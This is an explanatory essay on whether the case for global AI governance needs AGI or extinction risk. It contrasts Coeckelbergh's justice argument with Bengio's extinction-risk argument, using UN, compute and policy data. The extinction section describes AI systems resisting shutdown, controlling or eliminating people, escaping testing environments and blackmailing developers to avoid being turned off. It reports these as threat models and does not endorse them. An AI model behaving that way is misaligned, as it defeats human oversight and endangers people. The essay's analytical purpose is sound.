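# Whether the case for global AI governance needs AGI or extinction risk

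## What global AI governance is, and when an argument needs a premise

Global AI governance is the effort to coordinate, across states, how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its supporters often want the same institutions for different reasons. Suppose two diplomats both back an international body that would examine the most capable AI models before their release. One fears that a future system could escape human control and wipe out humanity. The other thinks that unlikely, but backs the body because a few companies, most of them in two countries, make decisions about AI that affect people everywhere, while most governments have no say. Both would vote for the founding treaty, but they might well disagree about who sits on the board, who pays, and whether the body should survive if the danger of extinction turned out not to be real.

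A milder version of this contrast appeared in Geneva in July 2026, on the eve of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting of governments, companies and civil society. In interviews published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, spoke of the divide between countries with strong infrastructure and research and those still struggling with connectivity. Bengio raised fairness too, complaining that the world has no good way to steer AI's benefits so that everyone shares them. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members include the philosopher Mark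 Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh's *The case for global governance of AI* (2024) argues that justice, equality and inclusion are reason enough for such governance, so doubts about artificial general intelligence do not justify rejecting it.

### Forms of global governance, from talk to verified limits

Global governance means the rules, institutions and agreements that coordinate conduct across states. It does not require a world government, and it includes councils and international agreements as well as agencies with their own powers. Some political scientists define it more broadly. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include any regulatory process beyond the nation-state, whether regional or global, and count companies and other non-state actors as participants. By that definition, the European Union's AI Act is global governance, although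 most of the world's governments had no part in writing it.

Tallberg and colleagues also distinguish soft law, such as guidelines and recommendations, from hard law, such as treaties and statutes. Proposals for AI spread out along a similar scale. From the least binding to the most, they run roughly as follows:

1. Dialogue and scientific assessment. Governments meet, and experts summarise the evidence for them. A state that takes part accepts no duty to change anything at home.
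2. Shared standards. States or companies agree on principles or technical norms. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, for instance, and a recommendation is soft law.
3. Capacity-building funds. Donors pay for computing power, data and training in countries that lack them. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI. A fund commits its contributors to pay, and perhaps its recipients to some conditions, but it leaves AI developers free to build what they like.
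4. Incident reporting. Developers or governments tell a common body when an AI system causes serious harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already keeps a database of incidents, and EU law will oblige providers of high-risk systems on the European market to report serious ones.
5. Mandatory testing. A developer may not release a model until independent evaluators have examined it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries have independent assessment of this sort, whereas assurance about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, rests largely on the goodwill of their developers.
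6. Verified limits on development. States agree to cap, slow or forbid some kinds of AI development, and inspectors check that they comply. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed a counterpart for superintelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the 2026 calls to pace frontier AI revived the question of limits.

The order is only approximate, because each form has weak and strong versions. A reporting duty with heavy fines binds more tightly than a testing scheme that companies can quietly leave. The work can also be split among institutions. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority, and divides its work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits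 and providing collective security. Preparation for existential risks from AGI falls under collective security, while access for poorer countries falls under benefit-sharing. Two people who say they favour "global governance of AI" may therefore be asking for different institutions, with different members and powers.

Two universal bodies exist as of December 2026, both at the least binding end of the scale. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 26 August, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created them and limited both to non-military AI. It gives neither the power to write binding rules, inspect a developer, order a test or impose a penalty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must produce one summary report a year, relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive",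 and may add thematic briefs. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report that July. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives it as more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The second session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must seek "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a UN review in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

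Some of those involved want stronger forms of governance. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) urged governments to use the first two sessions to agree on frameworks for evaluating frontier AI and for capacity and access, among other things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, which would be hard law, at the General Assembly in September. Governments are not yet close to agreement. The Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs of the first Dialogue conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

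### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Catastrophic harm is a wider term that also covers disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a pandemic that killed fifty million people.

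People dispute the definition of AGI mainly because they measure different things. *AGI*, by the evaluation organisation METR, collects several definitions. One from 1997, from discussions of international security, is based on how a machine compares with the human brain in complexity and speed, and whether it could serve in any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The most common definition, according to METR, is based on the range of cognitive tasks on which a system equals or beats people.

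A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A program might answer expert science questions better than most scientists but be unable to keep track of a month-long project. It would do well on a long list of cognitive tasks, but few employers could give it a whole job. The UN panel's July 2026 report described similar unevenness. The best models correctly answered around 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023, yet the panel still listed reliability, work with physical systems and complex multi-step projects among their limitations. The definitions also leave open how many tasks make up "most" and whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

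Someone who says "I doubt AGI" may mean that nobody will build such a machine, that the word is too vague to support a forecast, or that the machine will come and prove manageable. The doubt about vagueness weakens worries about safety the least, because people can state many of those worries without the word. For example, the UN panel reported that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and the truth of that finding doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the systems AGI.

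### Necessary premises, sufficient premises and independent supports

A premise is necessary to an argument if the conclusion no longer follows once someone takes the premise away. A set of premises is sufficient if, taken together, they establish the conclusion with nothing added. Both notions apply to the argument from extinction, which in its barest form goes like this:

- AGI could cause human extinction.
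- States ought to prevent that.
- No state can prevent it alone.
- Therefore states should govern AI together.

The argument from extinction fails without its first premise, which is about AGI. Its conclusion may still be true, because another argument that doesn't use that premise may support it. For example, one could argue that AI's benefits and power over AI are unfairly distributed among countries, that states ought to correct this, and that no state can do so alone, so states should govern AI together.

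Coeckelbergh claims that his own version of the argument does not need AGI and that "there are sufficient risks left" without it. These claims need different kinds of support. The first needs only a decent argument that never mentions AGI. The second requires showing that the remaining premises are true and that they support the particular conclusion, which might be anything from an annual meeting to an inspectorate with the right to halt a training run. Risks that are serious enough to justify the meeting may not be enough to justify the inspectorate.

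Dropping a premise from an argument can never lower the probability that all the others are true, but replacing it with a new premise can make the argument weaker. The justice case replaces the extinction premise with the premise that states owe something to people beyond their borders as a matter of fairness, so it is safer only if the new premise is more probable than the old one. Someone who gives the extinction premise a probability of 0.3 and the fairness premise 0.2 should find the justice case more doubtful, while someone who reverses those figures should find it less so.

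Each premise can also be enough by itself to support the conclusion, in which case a critic has to refute all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the fairness premise has a probability of 0.5 and the extinction premise 0.3, and that the two are independent. If the case for global governance needs both, its probability cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If it needs only one, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 0.65.

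Such arguments are rarely fully independent, though. Both arguments above assume that no state can do the job alone and that states acting together would do it better. If those shared assumptions have a joint probability of 0.8, the total falls from 0.65 to 0.52. A critic who rejects them can reject both arguments without discussing AGI or justice. Probabilities of this kind also don't capture the possibility that each reason is sound but too weak to justify a burdensome measure by itself, while the reasons together are enough.

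### Four senses of robustness

Whether the justice case is more robust than the extinction-risk case depends on which of at least four senses of "robust" we use.

An argument is logically robust if it still supports its conclusion when a given premise is removed. For example, an argument for global AI governance based on unequal access to AI would still hold if AGI proved impossible.

Evidential robustness is how likely an argument's premises are to be true. "Most countries have no voice in AI governance" is a claim about the present that researchers can check, whereas "superintelligence could end humanity" is a forecast. The UN panel cites an estimate by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Even a checkable premise can become outdated. The estimate dates from 2025, before delegations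 from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue, though it is unclear how much of a voice the two-day meeting in Geneva gave them.

An argument is practically robust if it supports the action the situation calls for. Unequal access, for example, is a direct reason to pay for computing power in poorer countries, but it seems a much less direct reason to cap the size of training runs in rich ones.

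An argument is politically robust if it persuades the people whose agreement the measure requires, so its robustness depends on the audience. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including academics and companies, ranked safety first. An argument that persuades a finance ministry may not persuade an AI laboratory. Sometimes one government holds both concerns. In September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

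## The case from justice, equality and inclusion

Coeckelbergh's paper is only four pages long. It came out online in 2024 and then in the March 2025 issue of the journal *AI & Society*, and its central argument takes up about a paragraph. In numbered steps it runs like this:

1. AI is becoming more powerful, and its effects cross borders.
2. We have a moral responsibility to ensure that AI benefits humanity as a whole, and to deal with the risks and ethical problems it brings.
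3. National rules protect only the people who live under them.
4. Global cooperation and governance are therefore the only means of meeting that responsibility fully.
5. So we need a global framework for governing AI, whatever individual countries do at home.

Step 1 is the easiest to support. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, notes that companies can copy AI and deploy it almost anywhere. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas Facebook took about ten months to reach one million. One supplier's mistake can also spread worldwide, as happened with non-AI software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

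Step 2, the moral premise, is vague. "We" might mean governments, companies, voters or all of them, but the conclusion needs it to include governments, since only they can sign treaties. "Benefits humanity as a whole" could mean that the world's total gains exceed its losses, that everyone gains something, or that everyone gets a fair share. If only the total mattered, AI could satisfy the premise by making rich countries far richer while leaving the rest as they were. Coeckelbergh's appeal to justice, equality and inclusion rules that out, but he doesn't say whether everyone should get a minimum or a fair share, and a fair share would cost rich countries much more.

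Coeckelbergh asserts step 4 more than he argues for it. By "fully", he means that a duty to everyone remains partly unmet as long as the rules reach only some people, which is consistent with the EU protecting Europeans.

### Doing without Hobbes and without AGI

Coeckelbergh considers two other arguments for global governance and says that his own does not depend on either. One comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that life without a state would be "nasty, brutish, and short". The same may be true of states with no authority above them. Each country neglects safety and ethics for fear that a rival will pull ahead, and this race to the bottom ends in injustice, insecurity, concentrated power and perhaps totalitarianism. A global authority could restrain them all.

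Coeckelbergh then grants the objection that a race to the bottom is not inevitable if countries regulate AI without anyone forcing them to. When he wrote, the EU was preparing its AI Act, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safeguards, and China had published rules for generative AI. But he says the moral argument still holds, because such "islands of regulation" do nothing for people who live elsewhere. The EU went on to adopt its Act in 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation restores some of the Hobbesian argument's force. Coeckelbergh's reply holds either way, as long as regulation doesn't cover the whole world.

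Giving up the Hobbesian version means giving up the argument for an authority strong enough to restrain states. That argument assumes that no state will hold back unless something makes its rivals hold back too. The moral argument supports only a "framework", which could be as loose as a council.

Coeckelbergh's case also doesn't need the argument from AGI. Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, want global governance because AGI or superintelligence could bring existential risks. Coeckelbergh distrusts this argument, partly because of the power it gives to executives like Altman. But he replies that "there are sufficient risks left" without AGI, which can be true even if the argument from AGI is right.

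His claim that the conclusion doesn't depend on AGI is modest, and it holds if the main argument does, since none of that argument's five steps mentions AGI. He never says that the justice case is more robust than the extinction-risk case.

### Harm and unfair distribution

The paper contains two arguments that Coeckelbergh doesn't separate. The argument from harm is that AI already threatens privacy, treats some groups unfairly, displaces workers, manipulates people and damages the environment, and that countries must deal with these effects jointly because they cross borders. The argument from distribution is that some countries and citizens gain from AI while others bear most of the risks, which is unfair. Coeckelbergh relies on the first argument when he sets AGI aside. He relies on the second to answer the objection that national regulation already exists, since his complaint about the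 islands is that living on one is a matter of luck. His conclusion mentions only the distributive aim.

Countries could reduce the harm AI does without sharing its benefits more fairly, and vice versa. If every country passed and enforced a good AI law, that would deal with most of the harm, apart from what spilled over from abroad, but a few rich countries could still own nearly all the computing power and keep most of the profit. If a generous fund gave every country the computers and engineers it needed, the complaint about unfair distribution would shrink, but fraudsters in one country could still use AI to rob pensioners in another.

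The case for a framework that includes everybody has to rest mainly on claims about distribution. The argument from harm implies that AI exporters should stop damaging a small country, but it doesn't obviously imply that the country should get a vote or a share of the computing power. The justice case is therefore easier to dispute than the talk of "sufficient risks" suggests, because nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to harm foreigners, but people disagree about whether we owe them equality. Statists about justice think we don't, because they hold that demands of equality arise only among people who share a state.

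### Who has computing power, who uses AI and who has a seat

Computing power is very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

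By these figures there is one AI power, the United States, with China a distant second, though people often speak of two. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. The United States itself depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. This concentration may last because, according to UNCTAD, data brings in revenue that pays for collecting more data, which tends to keep the leaders ahead.

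Use of AI is spread more evenly. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. A Chinese news story on Microsoft's next report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives figures of 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter. Both sources describe the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points between the two quarters. But use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South, and people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI.

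AI use in the worst-off countries is below these averages. An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, put use below 10% in some of the least developed countries and estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI (electricity, an internet connection and computing). Language also matters. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

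A country can evidently use AI heavily without owning much of the world's computing power. The United States has most of the world's AI hardware but ranked only 21st for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33.0%, while Singapore reached 64.3%. A country that uses AI without owning much hardware has far less influence over what companies build, what they charge and whether they keep the service running, so its complaint would be more about influence than access.

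The best-known figure on governance, an estimate of 118 absent countries, is dated. It comes from a 2024 count by the UN's advisory body on AI, which found that those countries belonged to none of seven initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The count left out UNESCO's Recommendation, which has the backing of far more countries. It therefore showed that most countries were outside a set of initiatives led largely by G7 members, not that they were absent from every discussion of AI.

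By 2026 many more governments were taking part. CADE reports that more than 60 ministers came to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, which is an exaggeration if the co-chairs' count of 163 delegations is right. The new scientific panel also draws members from many countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists experts from Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, among many others, and two from the United States.

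These places carry little power because neither body can bind anyone, and the United States, the country that matters most, has resisted even this much. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Many governments are also poorly prepared to use their places. According to UNCTAD, less than a third of developing countries had an AI strategy in 2025. The premise that most countries have no place in AI governance is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but there is now a stronger case that a few companies control the technology.

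### A country with no AI law

An imaginary country of six million people has no AI law. Its health ministry is short of doctors, so nurses in village clinics type patients' symptoms into a chatbot that suggests how urgent each case is. An American company built the chatbot and runs it from abroad. It works well in English, but the company had little training text in the national language, and in that language the chatbot often misses the signs of a dangerous infection. As a result, nurses send home patients who should be in hospital.

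Coeckelbergh's first and third steps both hold here. A decision in California about training data affects patients in a village clinic, and European law does not protect them, however strictly it regulates the same chatbot in a hospital in Lyon.

In a country with a capable regulator, a national law requiring companies to test such systems in the local language might be enough, without any global governance. But UNCTAD argues that smaller countries, particularly poor ones, may lack the institutions and economic weight to regulate large multinationals, which have less need for good relations with their governments than with those of big markets. The company might refuse to hand over its test results, or it might switch the service off, which would leave the clinics without a chatbot and still short of doctors.

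American law could also remove the harm to the patients, without any international body, by making American companies meet the same safety standards abroad as at home. So, contrary to step 4, global governance isn't strictly the only way to protect them. But American law can't give the patients a say. Congress would decide which languages and risks mattered, and a later Congress could reverse those decisions. Anyone who objects to that is appealing to inclusion, the idea that people affected by a decision should have some part in making it, however well they are treated.

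Now suppose the company fixes the chatbot so that it makes no more mistakes than a good doctor. The harm is gone, but the country still pays a foreign supplier for something it can't adapt or replace. Whether the country still has a complaint depends entirely on what countries owe one another as a matter of fairness. A sceptic would say that the country has gained from a deal it was free to refuse. Defenders of the justice case have to reply that the terms were unfair, or that a ministry without enough doctors was never really free to refuse them.

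### New America's proposals for a just transition

Coeckelbergh leaves the form of the framework open. *Unlocking a Just AI Transition*, published by the American think tank New America in autumn 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, is more detailed. It calls for developing countries to have an equal seat in global AI governance and access to the most advanced models. It also calls for rich governments and foundations to fund connectivity, computing power and data, partly through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Finally, it proposes an international body, similar to the World Trade Organization, that could hear claims about harm from AI and provide redress. In the clinic example, a seat would let the health ministry press for tests in its own language, access would let local engineers improve the chatbot, and the claims body would let the patients' families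 seek redress.

The article supports these demands with both present harms and forecasts. Chatbots threaten to replace call-centre workers in the Philippines and copywriters in Kenya, while the new jobs in labelling data and moderating content are precarious and badly paid. The article also cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that rich countries could gain up to five times as much from AI as developing ones by 2030. Such projections are much less certain than the figures on computing power, and even if this one is right, every country could still gain something. The projection supports a complaint about fair shares, but it doesn't show that AI will make poor countries worse off.

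In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023), who both work with New America, take as their model for an AI institution Gavi, the vaccine alliance of governments, foundations and companies that has immunised nearly 900 million children in developing countries. An equivalent for AI would pay for the data and infrastructure that poorer countries need to compete. Gruver-Barr and LaForge don't expect rich countries to be generous, noting that they have fallen billions of dollars short of their climate pledges, and see no prospect of direct payments to poor countries. Funding was still unresolved nearly three years later. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. That same month, the UN Secretary-General was still preparing his recommendations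 for a Global Fund for AI, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

Gruver-Barr and LaForge also oppose pauses in AI development and licences for AI models. "AI is not a weapon of mass destruction; it is software," they write, and they think licences would protect big companies from new competitors. In their version of the justice case, they want more sharing of AI and, in some respects, less control over the people who build it.

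### Whether global rules would hinder innovation

OpenAI and other large companies complained that the EU's AI Act could hold back innovation, and global rules could face the same objection. Coeckelbergh replies that people raise this worry about national rules too, so it doesn't count against global governance in particular. He adds that the technology industry itself calls for regulation, presumably because stable rules make it easier to plan, and that the extent of the rules is open to discussion.

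The industry's support is weak evidence. A large company may welcome rules that it can afford to follow but a start-up can't, which is why Gruver-Barr and LaForge object to licences. Coeckelbergh himself warns that big technology companies could monopolise the regulation of AI as well as its development. He also offers no evidence about how regulation has affected the pace of innovation.

His argument is stronger when he treats the objection as one about the content of the rules. A yearly scientific report does not slow developers down. A fund for computing power would probably increase innovation in countries that now have little of it. Mandatory testing does take time and money, but a global test might cost companies less than the alternative. UNCTAD warns of a patchwork of incompatible regimes, and a company will spend less on one test that a hundred countries accept than on a hundred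 separate tests. The global test saves companies nothing if governments insist on their own tests as well.

Some useful rules will delay useful products, and the delay may harm poor countries most. If a chatbot for village clinics saves more patients than it fails, six more months of testing will lead to deaths it could have prevented. An appeal to justice doesn't settle what to do in that case, because the patients whom testing protects live in the same villages as those whom the delay harms.

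### Coeckelbergh's turn to survival and peace

Coeckelbergh had become less hopeful about moral argument by July 2025, when he published *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*. Besides cultural differences and the neglect of animals and the environment, the paper discusses nationalism, the rivalry between the United States and China, and governments that weaken or leave international institutions. He repeats the moral case for global governance and suggests ways to act on it, such as starting with soft law, building agreement region by region and paying for poorer countries to take part. But he says all this is unlikely to succeed in a political context "increasingly deaf to morality, empathy, and respect".

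Coeckelbergh proposes a contractarian argument for governments that won't listen to moral reasons, one that justifies rules by showing that every party is better off with them. If each country pursues only its own advantage, they all end up in what Hobbes called the state of nature, with AI as one more means of conflict. To survive and have peace, they should accept some limits on their sovereignty and agree on a "global AI contract with some minimal norms". Coeckelbergh describes this argument as practical, not moral. It draws on the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who in 2022 used Hobbes to argue for a world government that would keep peace between nations and deal with crises such as the environmental one. Coeckelbergh suggests that combining moral and contractarian reasons may be the realistic way forward, though he expects little success without deeper political change.

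The new argument is about survival, but it doesn't need AGI, because states could fight a ruinous war with much less capable systems. It fits the existing institutions poorly, though, because the UN's panel and Dialogue are limited to non-military AI, which excludes the weapons that would matter most in such a war.

Coeckelbergh therefore returned in 2025 to the Hobbesian argument he had called unnecessary in 2024. This is consistent with his earlier claim that moral reasons justify global governance, which he does not withdraw. He concedes that those reasons may fail to persuade the governments whose consent global governance requires, but that would not make the reasons less sound. Of the four kinds of robustness, his concession affects only the political kind.

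Even so, the concession gives up a lot, because an argument from mutual advantage leads to a different conclusion. In a bargain, each party gets terms that reflect what it can offer or threaten. Hobbes could assume that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest in their sleep, but states are far from equal in AI. The United States and China could make a pact that kept the peace between them and gave the country with the clinics no computing power, no vote and no redress.

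New America's writers try to close this gap by appealing to the self-interest of rich countries. They warn in both articles that a growing divide over AI will feed populism, migration and conflict, and Gruver-Barr and LaForge add that such crises cross national borders. They may be right, but if that is the reason to share AI, how much a poor country receives will depend on how much trouble it could cause, and a small, peaceful country far from any rich one can cause very little.

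## The case from AGI and the risk of extinction

A small, peaceful country gets little from a bargain based on how much trouble it could cause. But if a company there could train a dangerous enough AI system, even a selfish government abroad would want someone to regulate that company. The extinction-risk case builds on this interest. In outline it runs:

1. AI far beyond human ability may arrive soon.
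2. It may escape human control, or people may use it to cause a catastrophe, and either could kill everyone.
3. One careless developer anywhere therefore endangers people everywhere.
4. Competition discourages companies and countries from holding back alone.
5. So the rules must cover every state where somebody could build such a system.

Yoshua Bengio gave the reasoning behind the second step in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He says that nobody currently knows how to make AGI or superintelligence behave as its developers intend. A system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it may resist people who try to switch it off. If it is capable enough, its safest course may be to control those people or get rid of them. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to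 the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and power.

Even if researchers solved the problem of control, a person, company or government could still misuse an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Bengio also thinks that AGI could lead to superintelligence within months. Once one system matches the best AI researchers, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies, all working on better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

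### From the Statement on AI Risk to "Pacing the Frontier"

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, publicly disagreed. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) took the split as a sign of great uncertainty and therefore a reason for more research. The statement mentions neither AGI nor any institution, and someone could sign it while wanting a treaty, national laws or only a bigger research budget.

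Later appeals were more specific about institutions. In 2024 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders that she then chaired. The group also joined the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, in an open letter, *Long view leadership on existential threats*, which argued that no country could tackle the biggest risks alone. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, write, "We have governed global risks before," and give nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples.

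Some warnings of existential risk are not about AGI. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence* cites AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons as examples of existential threats, and lists them beside unemployment and inequality. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, is closer to Bengio. New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reports his warning that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. A week later he wrote that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He was referring to existing harms as well as runaway models.

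Many of the people who build frontier models accept part of the argument too. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

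They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter never mentions extinction. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, called it "softpedaling", while thezvi thought the vagueness made so many signatures possible. If thezvi is right, the number of signatures is a guide to how many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not much of a guide to how many expect a catastrophe. The signatories' comments vary a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", whereas his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

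### Why one developer outside the rules matters so much

Suppose, for illustration, that each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The probability that none of them causes one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten developers at 1% each, that is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

Now suppose that safety rules cut a developer's risk to a tenth, from 1% to 0.1%. If the rules cover all ten developers, the total risk falls to about 1%. If they cover nine and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls only to 1.9%, and about half of that comes from the tenth. If the tenth exploits its rivals' caution by cutting corners and its own risk rises to 5%, the total is 5.9%, and the rules lose more than half of their benefit.

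If nine out of ten suppliers of medical chatbots obey a good safety law, roughly nine-tenths of patients are safer, and the tenth supplier can't undo that. But if one AI developer caused human extinction, the people served by law-abiding developers would die too, so the case from extinction risk needs wide coverage more than most arguments for regulation do.

The assumption of independence probably makes the total too high. If all ten developers use similar methods, and those methods are either safe or unsafe, the developers will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 1%. But the calculation also includes only one chance of failure per developer. If each of the ten trains one model a year, and each model carries an independent 1% risk, the total after five years is almost 40%.

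Only developers who could build such a system count towards *n*, and there are few of them now. The United States and China have about 82% of the AI computing power added since 2022, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. Ball thinks those two countries would be enough to begin with. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) also proposes starting with a core group, but wants the rules to apply universally in the end, so that no country can impose unacceptable risks on the rest. As computing gets cheaper, more countries will be able to host a dangerous project. "Global" here describes whom the rules must bind. The country with the village clinics would have to promise not to shelter an unregulated developer, but this argument gives no reason to grant it a vote or any computing power.

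### The expected loss among people alive today

With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, roughly as many as died in the Second World War by the higher estimates. The 1% is again only an illustration. The case for preventing extinction therefore doesn't depend on the view, held by some philosophers, that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent the lives of countless future people.

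The case doesn't depend on much concern for foreigners either. The same 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of about 3.4 million Americans, so an American government that cared about nobody else would still have a strong reason to prevent it. This is an advantage over the justice case, because a statist about justice, who denies that we owe foreigners equality, can accept all of the argument.

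Still, an expected loss of 80 million lives does not justify every measure against it. A measure is worth taking only if it reduces the risk enough to make up for its downsides, which may include deaths. Bengio accepts that slowing down could mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, and thinks the delay is worth it. Whether he is right depends on what people do with the extra time. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean three million more deaths, and it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to make up for them. The delay would easily be worth it if a year of safety research lowered that chance from 1% to 0.9%, saving eight million lives in expectation, but not if the research made no progress.

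AI has never caused an extinction, so none of these probabilities can be estimated from past cases. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million would calculate an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which would justify some research but hardly a worldwide inspection system.

### Whether developers can hold back alone

The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the fourth step. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compare the problem to arms control. DigiconAsia reports that they think a meaningful pause would need several major laboratories in different countries to act together under common rules, and that restraint between the United States and China could break down if either feared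 falling behind.

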